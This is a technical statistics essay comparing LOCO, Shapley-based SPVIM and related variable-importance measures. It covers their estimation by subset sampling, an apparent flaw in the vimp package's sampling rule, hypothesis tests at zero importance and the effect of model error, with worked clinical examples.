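In *Feature Importance*, Verdinelli and Wasserman conclude that LOCO is simpler than Shapley values and takes far less computation, and that Shapley values add little to it. With 20 variables, LOCO requires 21 models, one with all the variables and 20 that each leave one out, while computing SPVIM exactly requires more than a million. Sampling the sets of variables reduces that number, but Verdinelli and Wasserman warn that an analyst with a large sample may still have to refit the model thousands of times.

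Their second complaint is that Shapley values do not solve the problem of correlation. They call any effect of correlations among variables on a measure of importance "correlation distortion". If a useful variable has many exact copies, LOCO gives each copy zero importance and Shapley gives each a share close to zero, so a reader could conclude from either measure that the variable does not matter.

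Verdinelli and Wasserman also construct the opposite case, in which a variable that does not appear in the formula for $Y$ can have a large Shapley value. Let $Y = \gamma(X_2 + \dots + X_d) + \varepsilon$, where all $d$ variables, including $X_1$, are exact copies with variance 1. They give the Shapley value of $X_1$ as $\gamma^2 d^2$, which cannot be right because the variables together explain only $\gamma^2(d-1)^2$. The copies share this total equally, so each gets $\gamma^2(d-1)^2/d$, which is 8.1 when $\gamma = 1$ and $d = 10$.

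This last example is weaker than it looks, because when the variables are identical, writing the formula as $\gamma(d-1)X_1$ gives the same prediction for every patient. Raskutti and colleagues make a similar point with two identical inputs. We cannot determine from the population which copy "really" appears in the formula, so an equal division is at least defensible. The objection is stronger for the bedside test, because the test is not an exact copy, the regression function is clearly $x_1$, and the 0.16 comes entirely from correlation.

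### Removing the effect of correlation

Verdinelli and Wasserman would like importance to depend on how strongly the regression function responds to a variable and not on how the variable is correlated with others. In a linear model, they think the natural measure is the squared coefficient. Dividing LOCO by the variance of the part of $X_j$ that the other variables cannot predict achieves this:

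$$\frac{E\{\mu(X) - \mu_{-j}(X)\}^2}{E\{X_j - E[X_j \mid X_{-j}]\}^2},$$

where $\mu_{-j}$ is the best function of all the variables except $X_j$. For the laboratory test, both the numerator and the denominator are 0.36, so this *normalized LOCO* is 1, the square of its coefficient. For the bedside test it is 0.

In nonlinear models, normalized LOCO can still depend on correlation. A second version, *decorrelated LOCO*, removes this dependence altogether. It is the value LOCO would have if $X_j$ kept its own distribution but were independent of the other variables. Computing it requires the regression function at combinations of values that may hardly ever occur, such as a very high laboratory result with a very low bedside one. Marginal SHAP has the same weakness. In one of Verdinelli and Wasserman's simulations, where one input was close to three times the square of another, the estimates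 of decorrelated LOCO were much too small because of such gaps in the data. They call the correction for correlation "a Faustian bargain" and recommend normalized LOCO instead.

Normalized LOCO also has drawbacks. It depends on units. If the laboratory switched to a unit that made its numbers ten times larger, the measure would fall from 1 to 0.01, while LOCO and SPVIM would not change. It can also be large for variables that predict almost nothing. In the earlier example with today's weight and last month's, each weight has a normalized LOCO of 1, but together they explain a variance of only 0.02. For exact copies, the formula is zero divided by zero. Verdinelli and Wasserman accept this because they think the importance of a variable that others perfectly duplicate cannot be estimated.

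### What LOCO misses

The example of the two hospitals is the best defence of SPVIM. Creatinine and urea can substitute for each other, so each has a LOCO of only 0.038. A reader who saw only these values could easily conclude that kidney function has little to do with length of stay, whereas SPVIM gives each variable 0.38. Williamson and Feng present this as a main advantage of their measure, because earlier population measures would give zero to two collinear variables that are each predictive, while SPVIM gives both the same positive value.

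Verdinelli and Wasserman agree with this but doubt that it solves the problem, and they suggest computing LOCO for groups of correlated variables. Creatinine and urea together have a LOCO value of 0.76, an importance that their separate values did not show. This works well when the groups are obvious. With dozens of variables correlated to different degrees, the analyst has to decide which variables belong in each group, and the values still do not add up to the total.

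Some measures give the bedside test zero importance even though their shares still sum to the total explained variance. *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2022) argues that Shapley effects violate the "exclusion property", which requires an input with a coefficient of zero to have an importance of zero. Its alternative divides the explained variance in proportion to what variables add after the others, instead of equally. With two variables, the shares are proportional to LOCO, so the laboratory test gets the whole 0.5 and the bedside test gets nothing, while creatinine and urea still get 0.38 each. Only the Shapley value satisfies all four axioms, and the proportional rule does not satisfy linearity. *Shapley effects and proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2023) applies both methods to estimates of the radiation dose that organs receive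 during a CT scan.

Wasserman later returned to the problem with a different aim. Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2026), in *Disentangled Feature Importance*, accept that LOCO is right for choosing variables, because it treats shared information as redundant. To describe which measurements carry the predictive information, they propose disentangled feature importance (DFI). It has three steps:

1. Transform the correlated variables into independent ones.
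2. Compute the LOCO importance of each independent variable.
3. Pass that importance back to the original variables according to how strongly each of them responds to each independent variable.

For the two tests, we can write $X_1 = 0.894Z_1 + 0.447Z_2$ and $X_2 = 0.447Z_1 + 0.894Z_2$, where $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are independent standard normal variables. The prediction is $X_1$, so $Z_1$ has an importance of $0.894^2 = 0.8$ and $Z_2$ has an importance of $0.447^2 = 0.2$. Weighting these importances by the squared coefficients gives $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$ for the laboratory test and $0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.32$ for the bedside test. Dividing by the outcome's variance of 2 gives 0.34 and 0.16, the same as the SPVIMs.

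But variables can be made independent in many ways, and the DFI values depend on which one we use. If we instead kept the bedside test as it is and replaced the laboratory result with the part of it that the bedside test cannot predict, DFI would be 0.27 for the laboratory test and 0.32 for the bedside test, which reverses the ranking. Du and colleagues acknowledge that DFI is a family of measures and that analysts must specify the transformation. In their example with two identical variables, each gets credit for all of the explained variance, so the values add up to twice the total. They warn that a large DFI value does not mean a variable is indispensable. SPVIM has the advantage of not requiring such a transformation.

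### Dropping a measurement and sharing credit

These measures suit different decisions. A hospital that wants to save money by dropping one measurement and keeping the rest should use LOCO. It would show that dropping the bedside test loses no predictiveness, while dropping either creatinine or urea alone loses 0.038. SPVIM would be misleading here because it gives urea 0.38, ten times the actual loss. LOCO also takes far less computation.

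SPVIM suits the hospital better when it wants to divide credit for the prediction among all the measurements, or when it doesn't yet know which of them will be available. A clinic that might end up with any subset of the equipment cares about how much a test adds across many subsets. Even then, the Shapley weights are a convention, and a clinic that knows how likely each subset is would do better to weight the gains by those probabilities.

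### Why no causal reading follows

Neither measure shows which variables to intervene on. The bedside test has an SPVIM of 0.16, but changing its reading, for example by recalibrating the machine, would not help the patient.

More generally, SPVIM depends only on the joint distribution of the variables and the outcome, and different causal relationships can produce the same distribution. Suppose the variables in Zheng and Raskutti's chain are normally distributed. If $X_1$ causes $X_2$, which causes $X_3$, which causes the outcome, then raising $X_1$ by one unit raises the outcome by one unit on average, just as raising $X_3$ does. The same distribution could arise if $X_3$ causes both the outcome and $X_2$, and $X_2$ causes $X_1$. Changing $X_1$ would then not affect the outcome. In both cases, the SPVIM of $X_1$ is 0.08 and its LOCO is zero.

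A cause can have an SPVIM of zero. Suppose half of all patients are severely ill, and a drug lowers their risk of death from 40% to 20%. The other half have a 20% risk without the drug. If doctors give the drug to every severely ill patient and to nobody else, 20% of each group die. Neither the drug nor severity helps to predict death, so both have an SPVIM of zero, even though withdrawing the drug would double the death rate among the severely ill.

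Williamson and Feng "caution against interpreting SPVIM estimates in a causal manner" and refer readers who want causal importance to causal inference methods. Marginal SHAP does not measure causal importance either. Its "interventional" label refers to changing a model's inputs, not to intervening on the patients.

If researchers assigned the drug at random, any difference in average outcome between treated and untreated patients, beyond chance, would be an effect of the drug, and the drug's gain in R-squared when added first would reflect that effect. Its SPVIM would still average that gain with its gains over other sets of variables, including sets that contain measurements taken after treatment. For example, if the drug works by lowering blood pressure, some of the importance due to the drug's effect would be assigned to a later blood pressure reading.

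## Estimating the measure by sampling subsets

Computing SPVIMs directly from the definition requires estimating a separate oracle for each of the $2^p$ sets of variables. For the 37 variables in Williamson and Feng's intensive-care records, that would take more than four years even at a thousand models per second. Williamson and Feng therefore fit models for a random sample of the sets, then use a regression on the models' scores to estimate the importance of all the variables at once.

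### The Shapley value as a regression

The regression treats each set of variables as one data point. The outcome is the set's score $v(s)$, and the inputs record which variables belong to the set. The aim is to find a number $\psi_j$ for each variable so that the score of a set is as close as possible to the starting score $\psi_0$ plus the numbers of its members:

$$\min_{\psi} \sum_{s \ne \emptyset, N} \binom{p-2}{|s|-1}^{-1} \Bigl\{ v(s) - \psi_0 - \sum_{j \in s} \psi_j \Bigr\}^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \psi_0 = v(\emptyset), \quad \psi_0 + \sum_{j=1}^p \psi_j = v(N) .$$

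The two constraints make the fit exact for the empty set and the full set. The solutions $\psi_1, \dots, \psi_p$ are the SPVIMs.

With the laboratory and bedside tests, only two sets remain in the sum. The laboratory test alone has an R-squared of 0.5 and the bedside test alone has 0.32. These add up to 0.82, but the constraint limits the total to 0.5. The regression subtracts 0.16 from each to remove the extra 0.32, because the two sets have equal weight. The results are 0.34 and 0.16, as before.

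Abraham Charnes and colleagues described this form of the Shapley value in 1988, and Lundberg and Lee used it to compute SHAP values. Williamson and Feng prove it by noting that the Shapley formula and the regression solution are both linear in the scores, so they only need to check payoffs that equal 1 for a single set and 0 for all others. If that set has $k$ members, with $0 < k < p$, both give each member $1/\{p\binom{p-1}{k-1}\}$ and each other variable $-1/\{p\binom{p-1}{k}\}$.

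The regression needs the constraints to give the Shapley values. The main text of Williamson and Feng's paper first presents it without them, giving the empty and full sets a weight of 1 instead. In Owen's three-player game, where the Shapley values are 4.5, 5 and 5.5 million, that version gives 4.75, 5.25 and 5.75 million, which total more than the 15 million available. The paper's proof and estimation algorithm both include the constraints.

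### The algorithm

Williamson and Feng's procedure for a sample of $n$ people has four steps:

1. Choose a number $\gamma \ge 1$ and draw $m = \gamma n$ sets of variables at random, with replacement. The probability of each set is proportional to its weight in the regression, and the empty and full sets have a weight of 1.
2. Fit a model for each distinct set drawn, and for the empty and full sets, using only the variables in that set.
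3. Score each set by cross-fitting. For example, split the people into five parts, fit the model on four of them, score it on the fifth, and repeat until every part has served once for scoring. The average of the five scores estimates $v(s)$.
4. Solve the constrained regression with the estimated scores, counting each set as many times as it came up in step 1.

Step 4 needs no other weights, because step 1 already draws the sets with probability proportional to their weights. The regression has a unique solution only if the draws include enough different sets, and Williamson and Feng ask for at least $p + 1$.

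The estimates always add up to the estimated score of the full set minus that of the empty set. An individual estimate can be negative, even though an SPVIM cannot. Williamson and Feng report that negative estimates are close to zero in practice and that their 95% confidence intervals include zero. An analyst can add a constraint to prevent negative estimates.

### Why a number of subsets proportional to the sample size is enough

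The estimates contain two kinds of random error. One comes from observing $n$ people instead of the whole population, and would remain even if the analyst fitted a model for every set. Using only $m$ draws of sets adds a second error, even if every score is exactly right. The two samples are independent, so the variances of the two errors add.

Williamson and Feng prove that in large samples the estimate for variable $j$ is approximately normal around $\psi_j$, with variance

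$$\frac{1}{n} \left( \sigma_{\text{obs},j}^2 + \frac{\sigma_{\text{sub},j}^2}{\gamma} \right) .$$

Here $\sigma_{\text{obs},j}^2$ measures the noise from sampling people, and $\sigma_{\text{sub},j}^2$ measures the noise from sampling sets. The second is divided by $\gamma$ because the variance from $m$ independent draws is proportional to $1/m$, which equals $1/(\gamma n)$. The theorem also requires the errors of the fitted models to shrink faster than $n^{-1/4}$.

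Suppose both noise terms equal 1 and the sample has 1,000 people. The standard error is 0.045 with $\gamma = 1$, 0.039 with $\gamma = 2$ and 0.033 with $\gamma = 10$. Fitting every possible set would lower it only to 0.032. So the number of draws need not grow faster than the sample, but it should not grow much more slowly. With only $\sqrt{n}$ draws, the error from sampling sets would eventually far exceed the other error.

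The noise added by sampling sets depends on how well the regression fits. If the variables are independent and their effects add up, the R-squared of a set is the sum of its members' SPVIMs. The regression then fits perfectly whichever sets the analyst draws, so $\sigma_{\text{sub},j}^2$ is zero. Redundancy and interactions worsen the fit and increase the noise.

The theorem holds the number of variables fixed while the sample grows, so it does not establish whether $\gamma = 1$ is adequate for an analysis with 200 variables. The best guide is the estimated variance. The R function that computes it, *R/spvim_ics.R* (2025), returns the contributions from people and from sets separately, so the analyst can see whether more models would noticeably narrow the intervals. A 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

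### Which subsets come up

A single variable is a far more likely draw than any particular set of 18, but there are far more sets of 18. To find how often each size comes up, we multiply the weight of one set of size $k$ by the number of such sets:

$$\binom{p}{k} \binom{p-2}{k-1}^{-1} = \frac{p!}{k!\,(p-k)!} \cdot \frac{(k-1)!\,(p-k-1)!}{(p-2)!} = \frac{p(p-1)}{k(p-k)} .$$

With 37 variables, the total weight is 37 for sets of size 1, about 19 for size 2 and about 3.9 for size 18. Sizes 36, 35 and 19, respectively, have the same totals. The total over all sizes is about 303, including a weight of 1 each for the empty and full sets. Sizes 1 and 36 together therefore get 74/303, or about a quarter, of the draws.

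These draws soon repeat, because each of these two sizes has only 37 sets. But more than 60% of the draws fall on sizes from 3 to 34, which have so many sets that almost every draw is new. On average, 4,000 draws contain nearly 3,000 distinct sets.

This does not match what Williamson and Feng report. They analyzed 4,000 intensive-care records, so a $\gamma$ of at least 1 means at least 4,000 draws, yet they say they fitted models for only 119 distinct subsets. Setting aside half of the records might reduce the number of draws to 2,000, but those would still contain about 1,500 distinct subsets. Under the paper's weights, about 125 draws would produce 119 distinct subsets, which corresponds to a $\gamma$ of 0.03.

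The number of distinct sets determines the computing time. Williamson and Feng say that this number is much smaller than $m$ in practice. The 119 sets took them two hours, so 3,000 sets would take about 50 hours at the same speed.

### The sampling rule in vimp

The software may explain this. The documentation for Williamson's *vimp* (2025), an R package that implements the method, describes drawing sets from the Shapley sampling distribution. The code that draws them, *R/sample_subsets.R* (2025), picks a size and then a random set of that size. But it picks size $k$ with a probability proportional to $\binom{p-2}{k-1}^{-1}$, the weight of one set, without multiplying by $\binom{p}{k}$, the number of sets of that size.

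For 37 variables and 4,000 draws, the two rules give the following averages.

| Size of the set | Sets that exist | Share of draws, paper | Distinct sets, paper | Share of draws, vimp | Distinct sets, vimp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 37 | 2 | 0.7% | 2 | 49.3% | 2 |
| 1 or 36 | 74 | 24.5% | 74 | 49.3% | 74 |
| 2 or 35 | 1,332 | 12.6% | 419 | 1.4% | 55 |
| 3 to 34 | 137 billion | 62.3% | 2,488 | 0.1% | 4 |
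| **Total** | | | **2,983** | | **135** |

The total of 135 is close to 119, which suggests but does not prove that the intensive-care analysis used the same rule as the R package. According to Ecosyste.ms' *spvim_supplementary* page, Williamson and Feng ran their analyses in both Python and R, and the R code does not show how the Python package, vimpy, draws its sets. Piwheels' *vimpy* page lists no release after June 2020, the month the paper appeared.

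The missing factor affects the estimates as well as the speed. The main estimation function, *R/sp_vim.R*, weights each set in the regression by how often it came up, as in step 4 above, and no later step corrects for the different sampling rule. With many variables, almost all the information then comes from sets that contain only one variable or lack only one. The regression gives each variable approximately the average of its gain when added first and its gain when added last, plus a constant that makes the total correct.

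That average is exact for two variables that overlap or interact, such as the two tests, even among many irrelevant variables. It can be wrong when three or more variables share information or act together. Suppose three of 37 variables are exact copies with an R-squared of 0.6, and the other 34 are irrelevant. Each copy has an SPVIM of 0.2. Under the package's rule, the estimates approach 0.29 for each copy and −0.008 for each irrelevant variable, however many people and sets the analyst samples. By default, the function replaces negative estimates with zero, so the reported values sum to 0.87 instead of 0.6.

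With two or three variables, the two rules give the same regression weights, so examples this small cannot reveal the problem. The package's test, *test sp vim*, uses two variables.

The code examined here dates from August 2025, when vimp 2.3.6 came out. R-universe's *vimp* page lists a later version, 2.3.8. Users can check the sampling weights in their own copy and correct them by multiplying the weight for each subset size by $\binom{p}{k}$. With ten or so variables, it is simpler to fit a model for every subset and use the exact weights, which also eliminates the noise from sampling subsets.

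### Why ordinary intervals fail at zero

The normal approximation behind the confidence interval for a variable's importance fails when the true importance is zero, so checking whether the interval excludes zero is not a reliable test of whether the variable has any importance.

If a variable adds nothing to any set, the oracle with the variable makes the same prediction for every patient as the oracle without it. Their scores are therefore equal in any sample, so the usual sampling error cancels out of the difference and $\sigma_{\text{obs},j}^2$ in the variance formula is zero.

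The estimate still varies a little because the two fitted models are not identical, but this leftover error is much smaller than ordinary sampling error. In a simple linear regression with one useless variable, the fitted slope is typically about $1/\sqrt{n}$, and the change in mean squared error is proportional to its square, $1/n$. With 10,000 people, ordinary sampling error is on the order of 0.01 and the leftover error is on the order of 0.0001. The leftover error also has a different distribution, which need not be normal or centered on zero.

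Noise from sampling sets can hide the problem, since a useless variable may get a nonzero estimate from an unbalanced draw of sets. This noise follows a normal distribution in large samples, but it shrinks as $\gamma$ grows, so sampling more sets makes the test less trustworthy. Williamson and Feng point out that a test based on the variance formula would fail to control false positives in the limit.

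The same thing happens with LOCO, as Wen, Ren and Zou (2026) explain in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate via Model-Agnostic Importance Measures*. The reason is that zero is the smallest value either measure can take. Small errors in the fitted models have no proportional effect on the score at a minimum. This is an advantage when the measure is above zero, but at zero it leaves nothing for a normal approximation to describe.

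### Splitting the sample

The solution that Williamson and Feng propose is to stop the noise from cancelling. They divide the people into two groups of sizes $n_1$ and $n_2$. From the first group they estimate $\psi_j + v(\emptyset)$, and from the second they estimate $v(\emptyset)$ alone. If the variable has no importance, both quantities are equal, but the two estimates come from different people and so differ by chance. The test statistic is

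$$T = \frac{\{\hat\psi_j + \hat v_1(\emptyset)\} - \hat v_2(\emptyset) - \delta}{\sqrt{\hat\sigma_j^2 / n_1 + 2\hat\sigma_\emptyset^2 / n_2}} ,$$

where $\delta$ is zero for a test of no importance, $\hat\sigma_j^2$ estimates the total variance term for the variable, and $\hat\sigma_\emptyset^2$ estimates the one for $v(\emptyset)$. At the 5% level, the analyst concludes that the variable matters if $T$ exceeds 1.645.

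This works for classification accuracy. If 75% of patients survive, predicting survival for everyone might be right for 74% of one group and 76% of the other. But the other three scores have no such noise to restore. A constant prediction has an AUC of 0.5 in any sample, and its R-squared and deviance are zero apart from the small leftover errors described above. For these scores, the only noise of ordinary size still comes from sampling subsets.

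Williamson and Feng state that the test has the correct rate of false positives without making this distinction. In their simulation, which used R-squared and $2n$ draws, the test had the nominal false positive rate for a useless variable. Noise from sampling subsets may explain that result, and if so, it would not hold for much larger values of $\gamma$.

Splitting also greatly reduces power, the chance of detecting a variable that matters. The genetic test from the earlier example raises accuracy from 0.75 to 0.79. With 1,000 patients and no splitting, the estimated importance of 0.04 would have a standard error of about 0.010, putting it 4.0 standard errors from zero. With two groups of 500, the denominator of $T$ is 0.031 and $T$ is about 1.3, which is not significant. The hospital would need about 9,600 patients to bring $T$ up to 4.0. Most of the loss comes from the noise that splitting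 is designed to add, not from the smaller groups.

### Testing against a small threshold

Setting $\delta$ above zero changes the hypothesis from "the variable has no importance" to "its importance is at most $\delta$". The second is often more useful to test. With enough data, a hospital could show that a measurement raises accuracy by 0.0001, but so small a gain would hardly justify buying a machine to take the measurement.

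A positive threshold $\delta$ also avoids the breakdown at zero. False positives are then hardest to control for a variable whose importance is exactly $\delta$, where the ordinary sampling error does not generally cancel. A variable with no importance has an estimate very close to zero, well below the threshold, so the odd shape of its distribution no longer matters. In large samples, an analyst could therefore use the whole sample to check whether a variable's estimate is significantly above $\delta$.

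For the genetic test with 1,000 patients and a threshold of 0.01, the unsplit estimate would be $(0.04 - 0.01)/0.010 = 3.0$ standard errors above the threshold. This is less than its distance of 4.0 from zero, but much more than the 1.3 from the split test of zero. If the analyst keeps the split and adds the threshold, as in Williamson and Feng's formula, $T$ falls to about 1.0.

With a threshold, the test cannot detect variables whose importance falls below it and has little power for those just above it. The analyst must also choose $\delta$ before seeing the estimates, since otherwise it is easy to pick one that gives the desired answer. The vimp package splits the sample and sets $\delta$ to zero by default, so an analyst who wants the more robust version has to set a positive $\delta$.

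### Cheaper models for the same subsets

With five-fold cross-fitting, 3,000 distinct sets require 15,000 fitted models. Adjusting a model that has already been trained is one way to reduce this computation. Singh, Pennella and colleagues (2026) do this for neural networks with yes-or-no outcomes in *Variable Importance Identification Through Lazy Training for Binary Classification*.

Lazy training starts with one network trained on all the variables. To estimate how well the others predict without a certain variable, it replaces that variable with its average and adjusts the network's weights. A full adjustment would mean training again, so the method approximates the network's output by a linear function of small changes in its weights. The best changes can then be found by logistic regression with a penalty on large changes, which is much faster than retraining.

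Singh and colleagues estimate how much predictive performance, measured by the log-likelihood, drops when a variable or group of variables is left out. This is a version of LOCO, not SPVIM, so a redundant variable such as the bedside test gets an importance of zero.

The same shortcut could in principle replace the separate fits in step 2 of the SPVIM algorithm. But the approximation is most plausible when the network's weights need to change only slightly, as when one of 37 variables is missing. When subsets are drawn using the Shapley weights, half of them lack more than half of the variables. A network trained on all 37 might need very different weights to make the best use of only one variable.

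The theory behind the shortcut also has a gap. It requires the number of weights to grow more slowly than $\sqrt{n}/\log n$, so the network must be small relative to the sample. But it also makes an assumption about how the network responds to changes in its weights, and the argument for that assumption relies on networks with many more weights than the data require. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove the assumption for the networks they use, and they check it by simulation.

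### Selecting among many variables

Testing many variables separately can also produce many false positives. If 200 variables are all useless, a valid test at the 5% level will flag about ten on average. Analysts who want a reliable list often control the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of useless variables among those selected.

Split-sample tests make this harder because their errors tend to occur together. In the SPVIM test for accuracy, the statistic for every useless variable contains the same difference, $\hat v_1(\emptyset) - \hat v_2(\emptyset)$. When $\gamma$ is large, nearly all the noise in these statistics comes from this difference, so an unlucky split can make almost all the useless variables look important at once.

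Wen and colleagues encounter the same problem with a different measure and solve it by making a new random split for each variable. The errors in the estimates for useless variables are then nearly independent and equally likely to be positive or negative. If 3 variables have estimates below $-t$ and 60 have estimates above $t$, we can therefore expect about 3 of the 60, or 5%, to be false discoveries. The method selects the lowest cutoff $t$ at which this share is acceptable. To recover some of the power lost by splitting, it also multiplies each estimate by a second statistic, computed without the split, that tends to be larger for variables that matter.

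This method also estimates a measure other than SPVIM. Wen and colleagues take the best model that uses all the variables, replace one variable with an "agent" such as a constant, and record how much worse the predictions become. This requires fitting only one model per fold, however many variables there are. In the example of the two tests, the laboratory test gets 1 and the bedside test gets 0 under squared error with a constant of zero.

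Replacing a variable without refitting has the same drawback as marginal SHAP. In the example with today's weight and last month's, each weight gets an importance of 1, although the two together predict almost nothing. The method suits an analyst who wants to list the variables the best model uses, but it leaves out every variable whose SPVIM comes entirely from correlation.

### Testing the variables that scored highest

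Another common practice is to rank variables by a Shapley score, keep the top few and test only those. If the ranking and the tests use the same data, the tests are biased, because a useless variable that reaches the top probably got there by luck. With 20 useless variables and independent tests, the smallest p-value falls below 0.05 in 64% of samples.

*Selective inference* corrects for this by measuring how extreme a result is among only the datasets that would have led to the same selection. Shida, Shiraishi and colleagues (2026) develop such a test in *Selective Inference for Shapley-Based Feature Selection in Nonlinear Regression Models*. They score each variable by how much it reduces the training loss of a penalized regression, averaged over sets of other variables with Shapley weights. With fixed basis functions, the scores and the conditions a dataset must meet to produce the same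 ranking and penalty are all quadratic in the outcomes, so the exact distribution of the test statistic can be worked out.

The result holds exactly in samples of any size, whereas Williamson and Feng's theorem gives an approximation for large samples. But the exact result requires fixed inputs and independent, normal noise with a known variance.

Of the three methods from 2026, this is the closest to SPVIM, since it averages gains with the same weights. But its target is different because its gains are reductions in a penalized training loss for a chosen set of basis functions, whereas SPVIM's are differences between oracles. The test also considers only the selected variables. Analysts who choose different basis functions therefore test different hypotheses.

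When Shida and colleagues add a variable to a set, they add functions of that variable alone, with no terms for its interactions with the variables already there. In the example of two random signs, only the interaction matters. If the four combinations of signs are equally common in the data, adding either variable to the empty set or to the other variable does not reduce the loss. Both variables therefore have an importance of zero in this test, although each has an SPVIM of 0.5.

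## Why errors in the fitted models matter little

The SPVIM estimator is a *plug-in estimator* because it replaces the oracles with fitted models and the population with the observed patients, with no further correction. The fitted models are *nuisance models*, meaning that the analyst needs them only to reach the answer.

Plug-in estimators often do badly with flexible machine-learning models. As Williamson and Feng explain, analysts tune a model to balance bias against noise in its predictions, which usually leaves too much bias for estimating a single number. SPVIM mostly avoids this problem because the oracle is, by definition, the function with the highest score.

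### Errors near a maximum

The oracle $f_s$ has the highest score of any function of its variables, so for any other such function $h$, the score $V(f_s + th, P)$ is highest at $t = 0$. If the score changes smoothly with $t$, its slope there must be zero, since otherwise a small step in one direction would raise the score above its maximum. For small $t$, the drop in score is therefore roughly proportional to $t^2$. This means a small error in the fitted model causes only a *second-order error* in the score, proportional to the square of the model's error, rather than a *first-order error*, proportional to the model's error itself.

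For R-squared, this holds exactly and for errors of any size. If $f$ uses only the variables in $s$, then

$$V(f_s, P) - V(f, P) = \frac{E\{f(X) - f_s(X)\}^2}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)} .$$

This is the earlier formula for excess squared error, divided by the variance of the outcome.

Penalties and early stopping often make a fitted model's predictions too close to the average. In the running example of the two tests, the outcome $Y = X_1 + \varepsilon$ has variance 2. Suppose the fitted model predicts $0.9X_1$ instead of $X_1$. The difference, $0.1X_1$, has a mean square of 0.01, so R-squared falls by $0.01/2 = 0.005$, which is 1% of its true value of 0.5. If the predictions of the models for all the other sets also shrink by 10%, both SPVIMs fall by 1%, from 0.34 and 0.16 to 0.337 and 0.158.

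SHAP values, by contrast, are directly sensitive to errors in the fitted model. They are linear in the model, so shrinking its predictions by 10% shrinks every SHAP value by 10%, whether marginal or conditional. Mean absolute SHAP falls by 10% and mean squared SHAP by 19%, because $0.9^2 = 0.81$.

| Shrinkage of the model | Loss of R-squared | Loss of mean absolute SHAP | Loss of mean squared SHAP |
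|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01% | 1% | 2% |
| 10% | 1% | 10% | 19% |
| 30% | 9% | 30% | 51% |

Squaring reduces the effect of errors only when they are small. The faulty model $2x_1$ has an error of 100%, which is still 100% when squared, so its R-squared was zero.

### Three sources of error

Let $f_n$ be the fitted model for a set $s$, and let $P_n$ be the sample of $n$ patients on which the analyst scores it. In their general framework for variable importance, Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues split the error of the estimated score into three parts:

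$$V(f_n, P_n) - V(f_s, P) = \underbrace{V(f_s, P_n) - V(f_s, P)}_{\text{sampling error}} + \underbrace{V(f_n, P) - V(f_s, P)}_{\text{model error}} + \; r_n .$$

The sampling error would remain even if the analyst knew the oracle. It shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/2}$, and it is the part that a confidence interval describes. The model error is the loss discussed above. The remainder $r_n$ is the difference between two sampling errors, that of the fitted model and that of the oracle:

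$$r_n = \{V(f_n, P_n) - V(f_n, P)\} - \{V(f_s, P_n) - V(f_s, P)\} .$$

If the two functions make similar predictions, an unlucky sample affects both scores in nearly the same way, and the remainder is small.

For the shrunken model $0.9X_1$, with normal noise and 10,000 patients for scoring, the sampling error has a standard deviation of 0.0071, the model error is exactly $-0.005$, and the remainder has a standard deviation of about 0.001.

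The remainder is reliably small only if the analyst scores the model on patients it wasn't trained on. Suppose an analyst fits a linear regression with 20 useless variables to 100 patients. The true R-squared is zero, but the model's average R-squared on those same patients is about 0.20. On new patients, the average would be about $-0.27$ if the variables are normally distributed. Cross-fitting avoids the inflated R-squared on the training patients by scoring each model on patients left out of its training. The remainder then behaves like an average of independent differences between the fitted model's scores and the oracle's, so it becomes negligible as long as the fitted model approaches the oracle, however slowly. Without cross-fitting, the theory would have to restrict how flexible the models can be.

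Cross-fitting and the sample-splitting in Williamson and Feng's test for zero importance serve different purposes. Cross-fitting keeps training separate from scoring, though every patient is eventually used for both. Sample-splitting divides the patients into two groups so that two sampling errors don't cancel. An analyst who runs the test needs both, with cross-fitting inside each group.

### How accurate the models must be

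For the confidence interval to be valid, the model error must become negligible next to the sampling error. If $\|f_n - f_s\|$ is the root mean squared difference between the fitted model and the oracle, the model error under R-squared is proportional to $\|f_n - f_s\|^2$. So we need

$$\|f_n - f_s\|^2 \ \text{to shrink faster than}\ n^{-1/2}, \quad\text{or}\quad \|f_n - f_s\| \ \text{to shrink faster than}\ n^{-1/4} .$$

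The shrinkage must fall faster than $n^{-1/4}$. With 10,000 patients, $n^{-1/4}$ is 0.1, the 10% shrinkage in the example, and the model error of 0.005 is about 0.7 times the standard deviation of the sampling error. With a million patients, $n^{-1/4}$ gives a shrinkage of 3.2%. The model error falls to 0.0005, but the standard deviation of the sampling error falls to 0.0007, so the ratio stays the same. A nominal 95% interval then contains the true R-squared only about 89% of the time, however much data the hospital collects.

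When the models improve fast enough, only the sampling error matters in large samples, and the estimate behaves as though the analyst had known the oracles. The plug-in estimator is then *efficient*, meaning that no other well-behaved estimator has a smaller variance in large samples under the same weak assumptions. For SPVIM, sampling subsets adds further error.

Whether a model can meet the condition depends on the number of variables and the smoothness of the regression function. *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers* (Audibert and Tsybakov, 2007) uses the standard rate $n^{-\beta/(2\beta + d)}$, where $d$ is the number of variables and $\beta$ measures smoothness, roughly the number of derivatives the function has. This is faster than $n^{-1/4}$ only if $\beta > d/2$. With two variables, a little more than one derivative is enough. With the 37 variables in the intensive-care records,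 the function would need about 19 derivatives, and 4,000 patients are too few to verify that.

Real regression functions may have a simpler structure. If the function is a sum of curves, one for each variable, and each curve has two derivatives, an additive model can reach the rate $n^{-2/5}$ whatever the number of variables. Williamson and Feng give additive models as an example of a method that meets the condition. They note that boosted trees may not meet it, but in their simulation with boosted trees, the error shrank as the theory predicts and the coverage of the intervals rose to 95%. They take this as evidence that the condition may need to hold only approximately. However, the simulation was a favorable case because each tree had only one split, so the boosted model could represent only sums of single-variable functions, and the true regression function was such a sum.

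### Two formulas for the same R-squared

The protection comes from the formula that the analyst uses, not just from the quantity being estimated. For the oracle, R-squared equals the share of variance explained:

$$1 - \frac{E\{Y - \mu(X)\}^2}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\mu(X))}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)} .$$

In the running example, both sides are 0.5. If we replace $\mu(X) = X_1$ with the shrunken model $0.9X_1$, the left side falls to 0.495 and the right side falls to $0.81/2 = 0.405$. The right side is then 19% too low, as is mean squared SHAP. With 10,000 patients, its error of 0.095 would be about 13 times the sampling error of the left side.

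The reason is that $\mu$ does not maximize the variance of the predictions. For any model $g$,

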